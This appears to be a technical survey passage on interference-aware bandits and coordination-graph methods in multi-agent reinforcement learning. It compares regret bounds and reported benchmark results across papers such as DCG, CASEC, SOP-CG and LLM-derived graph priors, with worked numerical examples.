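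These results concern the number of rounds, and the algorithm relies on another procedure to find the best joint action in each round, which is NP-hard on general networks. Jamshidi and colleagues cite a 2026 result that an exact search takes time exponential only in the treewidth of the squared network, which joins units that are neighbours or share a neighbour. For the row this treewidth is 2, so variable elimination would be fast. In their simulations with up to 12 units and two treatments, the grouped method had lower regret than both methods of Agarwal and colleagues and two standard methods. These tests were small enough to list every joint action.

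### Contexts without edges

Neither of these interference models has a context. Xu, Lu and Song added a context in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Interference* (2024), and described their work as the first on interference in contextual bandits with several units per round. That is true only among papers that use the statisticians' vocabulary, since MACUCB and the 2011 model of Amin and colleagues also had contexts and interacting agents.

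In the model of Xu and colleagues, unit $j$ has a context $x_j$ and produces an effect $f(x_j,a_j)$, which reaches each unit $i$ with a known strength $W_{ij}$ between −1 and 1. Unit $i$'s reward is the sum of the effects that reach it, plus noise. Adding up all the rewards gives

$$\sum_i \sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j,a_j) = \sum_j \omega_j\, f(x_j,a_j), \qquad \omega_j = \sum_i W_{ij}.$$

Each term now contains only one unit's treatment, so the experimenter can choose for each unit separately, using its context and the sign of its weight $\omega_j$. For example, if an advertisement is worth 1 to the person who sees it and takes 0.6 away from each of two friends, the weight is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and the best choice is to withhold it.

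The effect $f$ is linear in the context, and each treatment has its own unknown list of coefficients. These coefficients are the same for every unit, so each reward helps to estimate all of them. Xu and colleagues adapted three standard exploration methods: occasional random choices, uncertainty bonuses and Thompson sampling. The regret is of order $\sqrt N \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of decisions across all units and rounds. The proof requires that contexts vary enough to separate the coefficients, that near-ties between treatments are rare, and that the algorithm assigns treatments at random whenever its data become too one-sided.

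Their test used a million film ratings from the website MovieLens, and the choice was whether to recommend a comedy or a drama. They built the strengths $W_{ij}$ from the similarity of users and generated the rewards from models that include interference. The new methods earned higher average ratings than versions that ignore interference. This shows a gain when such interference exists, but it is not evidence that MovieLens users influence one another this way.

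People may also arrive one at a time, with each treatment affecting those who come later. Xiang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Foresighted Online Policy Optimization with Interference*, give the example of a hotel whose price today influences its later profits. The outcome of person $t$ is a linear function of that person's context and treatment, plus $\gamma\sum_{s<t} w_{ts}a_s$. The learner knows the weights $w_{ts}$ but must estimate $\gamma$. The best rule is to treat person $t$ if the direct gain plus $\gamma\sum_{s>t}w_{st}$ is at least zero. If a discount brings in 5 from today's guest but costs 7 in later bookings, a policy based only on today's guest offers it and the foresighted policy does not. Xiang and colleagues prove that their method's regret grows more slowly than the number of people $T$, whether or not regret includes effects that have yet to appear.

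Both models are easy to optimize because their coordination graphs have no edges, so a unit's best treatment doesn't depend on other units' treatments or contexts. Junction 3, by contrast, must switch when a context that affects only junctions 1 and 2 changes. An additive model fitted to randomly chosen lights in rush hour would be $4.5 + 0.75\,a_1 + 0.25\,a_3$, without the two product terms. It would predict 5.5 for both MMM and MSM, which actually earn 8 and 3.

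In *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference*, Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky (2026) test how much this simplification can increase regret. Their experiment has eight units on a random network, and at most three can be treated per round. Rewards include a term for each pair of treated neighbours. The table gives the median regret after 2,000 rounds for Thompson sampling with and without these terms in its model.

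| Share of the reward due to pair terms | With pair terms | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| About 3.5% | 141 | 101 |
| 25 to 30% | 134 | 4,358 |

The additive version does slightly better when the pair terms hardly matter because it has 36 unknowns instead of 204. When the pair terms do matter, it settles on the wrong units and keeps losing reward.

### What an unknown network costs

When nothing limits the number of neighbours, Jamshidi and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that do worst on the complete network, where every unit affects every other. The regret of such an algorithm on any given network, multiplied by its regret on the complete network, is at least of order $K^nT/n$. An algorithm with the best possible rate on the complete network, $\sqrt{K^nT/n}$, therefore cannot have a better rate on a sparse one. No algorithm can improve on this rate for every network, so it is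 defensible to assume from the start that every unit affects every other. However, the theorem requires more than about $1.4n$ treatments, or at least 15 for ten units, so it does not cover the common case of treatment or no treatment.

If each unit has at most $s$ neighbours, Agarwal and colleagues can replace least squares with the *lasso*, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. The average regret per unit is then of order $n^{1/3}(K^sT)^{2/3}$. They say that the exponent 2/3 cannot be improved when the network is unknown. This can be true only while $T$ is small compared with the number of joint actions, because an ordinary bandit algorithm over all $K^n$ of them has regret that grows as $\sqrt T$. The method is also hard to compute, because the regression starts with all $K^n$ terms. Gleich and colleagues put its practical limit at about a dozen units.

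Additive effects make larger populations manageable. *Learning to target with network interference* (Wang, Bastani and colleagues, 2026) studies $n$ people whom the experimenter either treats or leaves alone. Each person's outcome is a sum of effects from at most $s$ people, so the best treatment for person $j$ depends only on whether the sum of $j$'s effects on everyone is positive. The paper compares a learner that sees only the total outcome with learners that see each person's outcome and differ in how much they know about the network. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 people who each influence three and are influenced by three, again without constants and logarithms.

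| What the learner sees and knows | Total regret |
|---|---|
| Only the total outcome | at least $1000\sqrt T$ |
| Each outcome, and who influences whom | $173\sqrt T$ |
| Each outcome, and how many people each person influences | $300\sqrt T$ |
| Each outcome, and only the limit of three influences | $208\,T^{2/3}$ |

The total hides the sparse structure, because each outcome depends on three treatments while their sum depends on all 100 and contains the noise of all 100 outcomes. A learner that sees each outcome without knowing the network has a lower regret bound than the total-only learner for roughly the first 12,000 rounds. After that its bound is higher, because it grows faster, as $T^{2/3}$. The crossover in practice could come much earlier or later, since this compares only bounds.

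Gleich and colleagues estimate the network itself. Their method keeps a guess of who is linked to whom and alternates two steps. It first samples plausible effects given the current links, using Bayesian regression. Then, for each pair of units, it samples whether they are linked, based on how well each possibility explains the two units' outcomes given those effects. After ten passes, it plays the best joint action for the sampled network and effects. For additive effects and at most $B$ treated units per round, they prove a Bayesian regret bound that grows as $\sqrt{nTB\ln(en/B)}$ if the largest loss in one round is fixed. The bound assumes exact draws from the posterior, so it does not cover the method with only ten passes.

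In the eight-unit test, the method that learns the links had median regrets of 141 and 134, compared with 1,571 and 2,435 for the method of Agarwal and colleagues. It had the advantage of knowing the form of the reward function, but it still did four to six times better in two further tests where it used a deliberately simplified form. In simulations on the real networks of a village with 63 households and a school with 121 pupils, its regret was about four times that of Thompson sampling with the true network. The gap widened when effects were not additive. With 40 units, its median regret was 1,441, compared with 56 for Thompson sampling with the true network, although it classified over 99% of the possible links correctly.

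### One hidden pair

To show that finding links has an unavoidable cost, Gleich and colleagues construct a hard case. The units form $p$ pairs, and only one pair is connected. Treating either of its members raises the other's outcome by a known amount $\gamma$, and no other treatment has any effect. The experimenter may treat one unit per round, and each outcome has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The problem is to find one good slot machine among $p$. Gleich and colleagues apply a classic theorem about slot machines and conclude that any algorithm with slowly growing regret on every such network must lose at least

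$$\frac{2(p-1)\sigma^2}{\gamma}\ln T.$$

The factor $p-1$ is sound, since even without noise the experimenter tries about half the pairs before finding the right one. The factor $\ln T$ does not follow, because the classic theorem applies when a neglected machine might turn out better than the best one so far. Here the experimenter knows that no pair can earn more than $\gamma$, so each success with the right pair is also evidence against all the others.

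A simple rule avoids the logarithm. It treats the pair with the highest average response if that average is at least $\gamma/2$, and otherwise tries every pair once more. After $m$ trials, the chance that a wrong pair's average is at least $\gamma/2$ is at most $e^{-m\gamma^2/8\sigma^2}$, and these chances add up to at most $8\sigma^2/\gamma^2$ over all $m$. The same limit holds for the chances that the right pair's average is below $\gamma/2$. The total regret is therefore at most $(p-1)(\gamma + 16\sigma^2/\gamma)$, however long the experiment lasts. With 50 pairs and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, this bound is 833, which the supposed minimum exceeds after about 4,900 rounds. The logarithm would return if the pairs could have effects of different, unknown sizes.

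### The models compared

In the next table, "separately" means that each unit's best action does not depend on the actions of others. The regret column shows only how regret grows with $T$.

| Model | Context the learner sees | Feedback | Graph | Regret | Choosing the joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | shared | team total | known | $T^{2/3}$, or $\sqrt T$ with Thompson sampling | elimination |
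| Lin and colleagues | one per agent | each agent's score | known, with the combining rule | $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ | elimination |
| Agarwal and colleagues | none | each unit's reward | known | $T^{2/3}$ or $\sqrt T$ | search over joint actions |
| Agarwal and colleagues | none | each unit's reward | unknown, at most $s$ neighbours | $T^{2/3}$ | search over joint actions |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | none | each unit's reward | known | $\sqrt T$ | elimination if the squared network is thin |
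| Xu and colleagues | one per unit | each unit's reward | known strengths | $\sqrt T$ | separately |
| Xiang and colleagues | the current person's | that person's outcome | known weights | slower than $T$ | separately |
| Wang and colleagues | none | each person's outcome | known, or only the number each person influences | $\sqrt T$ | separately |
| Wang and colleagues | none | each person's outcome | unknown, at most $s$ influences | $T^{2/3}$ | separately |
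| Gleich and colleagues, additive effects | none | each unit's outcome | unknown | $\sqrt T$, averaged over the prior | the $B$ units with the highest scores |

No row in the table combines a context with an unknown graph. Xu and colleagues leave unknown interference strengths to future work, while Agarwal and colleagues, whose method can learn the network, leave contexts to future work.

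## Neural payoffs and learned graphs (2019 to 2026)

Unlike those bandit methods, neural networks can handle both a context and an unknown graph, but they lack regret bounds. A network can take a camera image or a list of queue lengths as input and predict similar payoffs in similar situations.

Many neural methods for teams use no graph. In value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2018, each agent estimates a value for each of its own actions from what it has observed, and the team's payoff is the sum of the values of the chosen actions. This sum is a factored payoff whose coordination graph has no edges. QMIX, from the same year, replaces the sum with a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. In both methods, each agent picks its own highest-valued action without exchanging messages.

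### When individual values mislead

Fitting such a sum to the three junctions can lead the team to a worse joint action. Suppose the team tries all eight joint actions equally often in quiet hours. The average total is 4.25 when junction 3 shows M and 3.75 when it shows S, so junction 3 prefers M. Junctions 1 and 2 prefer S, and the team chooses SSM, which earns 5 instead of 7. Junction 3 avoids S because its average for S includes the rounds in which junction 2 shows M. The mistake corrects itself once junction 2 has settled on S, because an occasional trial is then enough for junction 3 to discover that S earns 2 more.

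The mistake is permanent if two agents have to change together. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2020) describes two hunters who have cornered a dangerous prey. The team's payoff might be as follows, with invented numbers.

| | Hunter 2 attacks | Hunter 2 does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 attacks | 10 | −3 |
| Hunter 1 does anything else | −3 | 0 |

Suppose each hunter has six actions, including attack, and both start by choosing at random. A hunter's average payoff is (10 − 5 × 3)/6 = −0.83 when it attacks and −3/6 = −0.50 when it does not. The best-fitting sum of individual values predicts −1.1 for the joint attack, which actually earns 10, and −0.4 when both hold back. Both hunters therefore learn to hold back. As they attack less often, the average payoff of attacking falls further, because the partner rarely joins in. With six actions, the hunters learn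 to hold back whenever the penalty for attacking alone is above 2.5.

Panait, Luke and Wiegand described this failure, called *relative overgeneralisation*, in 2006. An agent judges an action by its average result over whatever its partners do, when it should consider how well the action could do if its partners chose the right actions. A payoff table for the pair removes the problem because it has a separate entry for the joint attack.

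### Which local payoffs are enough

Castellini and colleagues measured how much the choice of scopes matters in games with six agents, a single decision and no context. Every sum of local payoffs they tried failed on one of these, the telegram game. They used a small network for each local payoff and trained the networks together on 100,000 random joint actions, so that the outputs added up to the team's reward. The scopes were single agents, all 15 pairs or all 20 triples. For comparison, they also trained one network with a separate output for every joint action.

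Four other games had these rules:

- In the dispersion game, each agent picks one of two actions, and the team earns the size of the smaller group.
- In the climb game, the team earns 6 if all the agents choose the first of three actions, nothing if only some do, and 3 if none do.
- In the penalty game, the team earns 6 if all choose the first action or all choose the third, and loses 6 if they mix these two. The second action is safe, and earns 3 if everyone chooses it.
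- In the radio game, each of six islands earns 2 for a message that gets through and loses 1 if a neighbour transmits at the same time.

The table shows how much payoff the team loses, on average over ten runs, when it follows the learned values.

| Game | Best payoff | Single agents | All pairs | All triples | Every joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Telegram | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
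| Climb | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Penalty | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Radio | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The climb result shows that larger scopes can lead to a worse decision when the data come from random play, even though triples can represent anything that pairs can. The networks learn by minimizing average squared error, and the best joint action is only one of 729, so a large error there barely affects the average. The best possible fit with pairs values the joint action worth 6 at 3.2 and those worth 3 at 2.1, which is the right order. The best possible fit with triples is more accurate overall, but it values them at −0.7 and 2.6, which reverses the order.

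The network with an output for every joint action could represent all these games, but it had not finished learning the climb game after 100,000 examples. In a version of the firefighting game with 8,192 combinations of types and actions, it found 656 of the 779 optimal ones. Networks factored into single agents found 700, and those factored into pairs or triples found all 779.

### One network for every pair

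Castellini and colleagues trained a separate network for each local payoff, so each pair of agents had to learn from its own experience. Böhmer and colleagues shared the networks instead. Their method, Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG), has three networks that all agents use. The first condenses everything agent $i$ has observed and done so far into a list of numbers $h_i$. The second, $f$, turns $h_i$ into an individual payoff for each of the agent's actions. The third, $g$, turns the lists of two neighbours into a payoff for each pair of actions. With $n$ agents and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of edges, the team's estimated long-run payoff is

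$$Q(a) = \frac1n\sum_i f(a_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{2|\mathcal E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in\mathcal E}\big[g(a_i,a_j \mid h_i,h_j) + g(a_j,a_i \mid h_j,h_i)\big].$$

Averaging $g$ over both orderings of the two agents makes the payoff independent of their order. Max-plus finds a joint action, and Q-learning trains all three networks from the team's reward. The designer chooses the graph, and Böhmer and colleagues recommend connecting every pair of agents if nothing is known about the task.

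When all pairs of agents share one learned payoff function, a success by any of the 28 pairs among eight agents improves the payoff estimates for the other 27. In a 2016 traffic study, van der Pol and Oliehoek had already used one learned payoff function on every edge of a graph of junctions.

DCG can also reduce the number of outputs $g$ needs when agents have many actions. In the battle game StarCraft II, an agent facing eight enemies has 13 actions, so $g$ has 169 outputs, and each step of experience trains only one of them for each pair of agents. DCG can write each entry of the payoff table as a sum of $K$ products, each multiplying a number for $a_i$ by a number for $a_j$. With $K = 1$, the network needs only 26 outputs.

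Böhmer and colleagues tested DCG on a hunting game with eight hunters and eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Each hunter sees only the 5-by-5 square around it. Two adjacent hunters who attack together earn 10 and leave the grid, so the best possible return is 40. Without a penalty for attacking alone, VDN did as well as DCG. VDN became unreliable as the penalty grew, and it failed completely at penalties of 1.5 or more. This threshold is lower than the 2.5 in the two-hunter example, probably because a hunter in the full game often has no partner beside the same prey.

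With a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent learners all ended with a return of 0, while DCG with a complete graph found a near-optimal policy in every run. A version of DCG that did not share networks learned very slowly. With a ring, line or star graph, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early captures were made by hunters who shared no edge, so no pairwise payoff could represent the reward.

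In a second game, one hunter can catch a prey alone, but a coin toss at every step decides whether a catch earns 1 or loses 1. Only hunters near one corner can see the indicator that shows the result. The methods without edges learned at best to herd prey into that corner. With DCG, one hunter can watch the indicator while the others hunt, because the payoff for a pair depends on what both hunters have seen.

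DCG and VDN performed about equally on six StarCraft II maps, so the pairwise payoffs brought no gain there. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that these maps probably don't involve relative overgeneralisation. DCG matched QMIX, then among the best methods on this benchmark, when the true game state was added during training.

### Keeping the edges with the most variable payoffs

A complete graph has 45 edges for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100, and all of them carry messages in every round. It also has many loops, which can mislead max-plus. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, therefore let the agents choose a smaller graph at each step. Their method, CASEC, learns shared payoff networks like DCG's and scores each ordered pair of agents by

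$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i}\operatorname{Var}_{a_j}\big[q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big],$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the pair's payoff given what both agents have observed. The variance shows how much agent $j$'s choice affects the pair's payoff when agent $i$ keeps its action fixed, and the maximum picks the action of $i$ for which it matters most. The team keeps a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest scores, and runs max-sum on them.

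In quiet hours, the highest score for junctions 1 and 2 is 1, because when junction 1 shows S, the pair earns either 1 or 3 depending on junction 2's choice. The highest score for junctions 2 and 3 is 4, because when junction 3 shows S, the pair earns either 0 or 4 depending on junction 2's choice. A team that may keep only one edge therefore keeps the one between 2 and 3. Those two junctions both choose S, but junction 1 no longer has any reason to prefer S, so the team may earn 5 instead of 7.

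The score also depends on how the learner has divided the payoff. If a pair's table depends only on agent $j$'s action, it can have a high variance although $j$ doesn't need to know what $i$ does. CASEC adds the average variance to its training loss, which should move payoffs that depend on one agent's action out of the pairwise tables and into the individual ones. Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability that removing an edge leaves the chosen actions unchanged, and this bound rises as the variance falls. But the tables are fixed once the agents have observed the context, and Wang and colleagues don't specify what is random.

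They tested CASEC on six tasks with 5 to 15 agents and searched for the best share of edges on each.

| Task | What the agents must do | Messages saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 15 sensors choose which moving targets to scan | 90% |
| Aloha | 10 islands send messages without interfering with neighbours | 80% |
| Pursuit | 10 hunters catch prey in pairs | 70% |
| Disperse | 12 agents go to the hospital that needs them | 60% |
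| Hallway | 12 agents in groups reach a goal at the same moment | 50% |
| Gather | 5 agents meet at the best of three places | 30% |

On the Sensor task, CASEC did better than DCG with a tenth of the edges. When Wang and colleagues removed edges from the trained DCG model, its return did not change, so its pairwise payoffs had not affected its decisions. They think a shared network struggles to represent the payoffs of so many pairs accurately. On Hallway, however, DCG's complete graph did better than the sparse one.

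On two StarCraft II maps CASEC beat DCG by a large margin, partly because CASEC describes each action by its effects, so experience with one action also trains the payoffs of similar ones. A complete graph with the same action descriptions caught up with CASEC after 5 million steps, which suggests that CASEC's sparse graph mainly made learning faster. Without the action descriptions, CASEC's learning diverged on one map, because errors in the payoffs led to poor graphs, which led to further errors.

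CASEC reduces only the number of messages that agents pass during the search. It must still compute the payoff table of every pair to rank the edges. The graphs it picks can contain loops, so max-sum may miss the best joint action. A person must also set the share of edges to keep in advance.

### Choosing among trees

*Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* instead starts from graphs on which the search is exact. It first tested max-sum on complete graphs with random payoffs, and the algorithm found the best joint action less often as the team grew. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best total on such graphs when agents may have many actions.

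The resulting method, SOP-CG, allows only graphs without loops. In its main version the graph is a tree that connects all the agents, and it can change at every step. The method treats the graph $G$ as the action of an additional, imaginary agent. The payoff of a joint action is then the sum of the individual payoffs and the pairwise payoffs on the edges of $G$, and the team picks

$$G^* = \arg\max_{G}\,\max_a\, Q(a; G).$$

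On its own, this rule is risky because it favours graphs that leave out edges with negative payoffs. If two robots are about to collide, a graph without an edge between them predicts a higher total than a graph that includes the penalty. Training works against this because the method records which graph it used and compares that graph's predicted total with the reward the team received. But there is no proof that the graphs or the payoffs converge.

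A game with 6 to 21 agents, randomly divided into groups of three, shows the benefit of exact search. Choosing action B reduces the reward by 0.5, and a group earns 2.5 if all three members choose it, but B is not available to every agent. SOP-CG reached the optimal return of 1 at every team size. DCG's search became less accurate as the team grew, and its return was low with 15 or more agents. With 21 agents, a tree has 20 edges, at most 14 of which can lie within the seven groups. The number of edges within groups rose to 14 during training.

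SOP-CG beat DCG, CASEC and the methods without edges on three of the six tasks that Wang and colleagues introduced. On Sensor, its return was more than double the next best method's. It also beat DCG and CASEC on two StarCraft II maps when all three received the same description of actions. A fixed line did much better than DCG's complete graph on Sensor, and a fixed star did much better on Disperse, but both did poorly on other tasks.

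SOP-CG limits the direct links between agents so that it can search exactly for the best joint action. A tree for 20 agents includes only 19 of the 190 possible pairs. Because a tree has no cycles, three agents who all share payoffs with one another can keep only two of their three edges. The search finds the best joint action for the chosen tree, but a greedy procedure chooses the tree and may miss the best one. A narrower version, which links agents only in separate pairs, can find its best graph exactly but can represent even fewer payoff functions.

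### How the learned graphs fared in later tests

In 2025, Gupta, Hare and colleagues extended this line of work with Deep Meta Coordination Graphs, which go beyond pairs by also representing indirect dependencies between agents. The group's 2026 paper, *SACHI*, reran several of the older methods on five small tasks but did not include the 2025 method. The table gives the final return over five runs, and higher is better.

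| Method | Reference | Crypto | Speaker-Listener | Adversary | Disperse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, no edges | −38.4 | 47.7 | −25.7 | 18.7 | −2.59 |
| DCG, complete graph | −27.3 | 50.0 | −21.2 | 40.4 | −1.16 |
| CASEC, learned sparse graph | −50.7 | 43.9 | −43.8 | 81.6 | −2.00 |
| SACHI | −25.4 | 48.0 | −17.2 | 85.0 | −0.37 |

CASEC's learned graph scored below the complete graph on four of the five tasks, and below VDN on three. This is weaker evidence against learned graphs than it seems, because three of the tasks (Reference, Crypto and Speaker-Listener) have only two cooperating agents and so only one possible edge. CASEC's poor scores on those tasks must come from dropping that edge or from the way it learns payoffs. On the other two tasks, CASEC clearly beat the complete graph once and lost to it once.

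SACHI uses a complete graph to pass encoded observations between agents, and has no pairwise payoffs. Learned weights set how much each agent takes from each of the others, and each agent then picks its own best action. In Reference, each agent knows only where its partner should go, so passing observations solves most of the problem by giving each agent the information it lacks. VDN and QMIX agents have to discover a way to signal that information.

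### Graphs whose nodes are actions

The same question of who sees what arises in *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026). Each node in the graph is one action of one agent, so six agents with two actions each give 12 nodes. Every node starts from its agent's encoded observation and receives information from all the other nodes through learned weights. Each agent combines its own nodes into a summary, and then all agents choose their actions at the same time.

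In the main test, six agents each receive a private random number $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if the two agents with the highest numbers act and no one else does, and loses 1 otherwise. If every agent acts when its own number is above a common cut-off, the best cut-off is two thirds, and exactly two agents act 32.9% of the time. The new method succeeded in 95.7% of trials, while the seven baselines ranged from 23.2% for QMIX to 45.0% for DCG. The new method again succeeded about 96% of the time in a harder version that adds a penalty when two agents with similar numbers both act.

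The paper treats 32.9% as a limit on independent agents and explains DCG's higher score by random variation and the effects of centralized training. However, DCG's agents exchange messages, so the limit doesn't apply to them. Pairwise payoffs can even solve the game exactly. Let $a_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ acts and 0 if it doesn't. The joint action that maximizes

$$\sum_i (3+\theta_i)\,a_i - 2\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j$$

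is always the one in which the two agents with the highest numbers act. A third agent would add less than 4 and cost 4 in pairwise terms, while a second agent adds more than 3 and costs only 2. DCG's failures in this game must therefore come from learning or from message passing, since its graph can represent the solution.

Gupta and colleagues also apply their formula to a simpler task in which exactly two of five drones must climb. They conclude that independent drones succeed at most 34.6% of the time, but this limit holds only if all the drones follow the same random rule. A team that agrees beforehand that drones 1 and 2 will climb always succeeds.

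An agent that knows all six numbers can tell whether its own is among the top two, so some of the gain in the main test must come from sharing observations. When the researchers removed the links between different agents' actions, performance fell to the level of independent learners. This doesn't show whether coordinating actions also helped, because the same links carry the observations. DICG, a baseline that also mixes agents' observations, scored no higher than 45%, which is better evidence that the action nodes help. The new method also had the highest final return on six particle-world tasks, small simulations in which agents move, communicate or chase one another.

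### Payoffs with a safety constraint

The next method adds a second kind of payoff to a complete graph. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues studied teams that must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. A common approach subtracts a penalty for collisions from the reward, but changing the size of the penalty then requires training a new model. Their method learns two payoffs for each pair of agents, $Q_{\text{prim}}$ for coverage and $Q_{\text{cost}}$ for collisions, and combines them only when the team acts:

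$$Q_{\text{prim}} + \lambda\,Q_{\text{cost}}.$$

If one action has values of 10 and −5 and another has 9 and −1, the team prefers the first when $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and the second when it is above. Max-sum with damping then picks the joint action. The same trained model can produce more coverage or fewer collisions, depending on $\lambda$.

The tests used 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents. The baselines were independent learners, QMIX, DCG and two versions of MAPPO, a method that trains each agent's policy directly. Each baseline needed a separate model for every balance between coverage and safety. With three agents, the new method covered 70% to 82% of the landmarks at safety levels of 93% to 99%, which no baseline matched. With ten agents, MAPPO reached similar coverage in some settings, but its results varied much more. The complete graph for ten agents has 45 pairs, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues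 suggest using sparse graphs to reduce the computation.

The collision payoff predicts what would happen if the team ignored collisions from the next step onwards. The executed policy takes them into account, so the paper's convergence guarantees do not strictly cover it. Very large values of $\lambda$ also made results worse, because agents swerved to avoid one predicted collision and caused another. The method therefore offers a choice of trade-offs but does not guarantee that the team will stay within a collision limit.

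### Asking a language model for the graph

A language model might be able to suggest which agents need to coordinate, as a designer who knows the task can. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna, 2026) tests this with five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A hand-written template turns each agent's observation into a sentence. At the start of each episode, the language model reads all the sentences and rates how strongly each pair of agents should coordinate, from 0 to 1. A graph network uses these ratings to mix the agents' encoded observations, and QMIX learns the action values. As in SACHI, the edges carry information between agents, and there are no pairwise payoffs.

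The table shows final returns over five runs, where higher is again better. The last two rows use graphs from two language models of the same family.

| Method | Push | Speaker-Listener | Reference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −13.7 | −27.9 | −39.6 | 15.2 |
| QMIX | −12.8 | −18.6 | −29.9 | 6.4 |
| DCG | −8.6 | −21.2 | −28.2 | 38.8 |
| Graph from the 1.5-billion model | −8.3 | −16.9 | −34.4 | 62.9 |
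| Graph from the 0.5-billion model | −19.0 | −19.3 | −45.1 | 60.8 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the best return on three of the four tasks, although its lead on Push is within the variation between runs. The paper describes it as second on Reference, but QMIX and DCG both did better. The main comparison with the baselines uses only this model, which favours the method because it was the best of the five language models on every task. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the returns on Push and Reference were below those of every baseline, so using a poor graph can give lower returns than using no graph.

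The language model's output could make little difference on Speaker-Listener and Reference, which have two agents each. The method divides each row of the matrix by its sum before using it, so if the model leaves the diagonal at zero, any positive strength it assigns to the pair becomes 1.

The largest gain was on Adversary, but the experiment did not include the same network with equal weights for all pairs, so it is unclear how much the language model's numbers contributed. The *SACHI* comparison is a partial substitute, because DCG, DICG and independent learners scored within about 2 points of their Adversary scores here. In that comparison, a graph network with equal weights for all neighbours and no language model scored 83.5, about 20 points more than the best graph from a language model. Most of the gain on Adversary therefore probably comes from letting the agents share what they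 observe.
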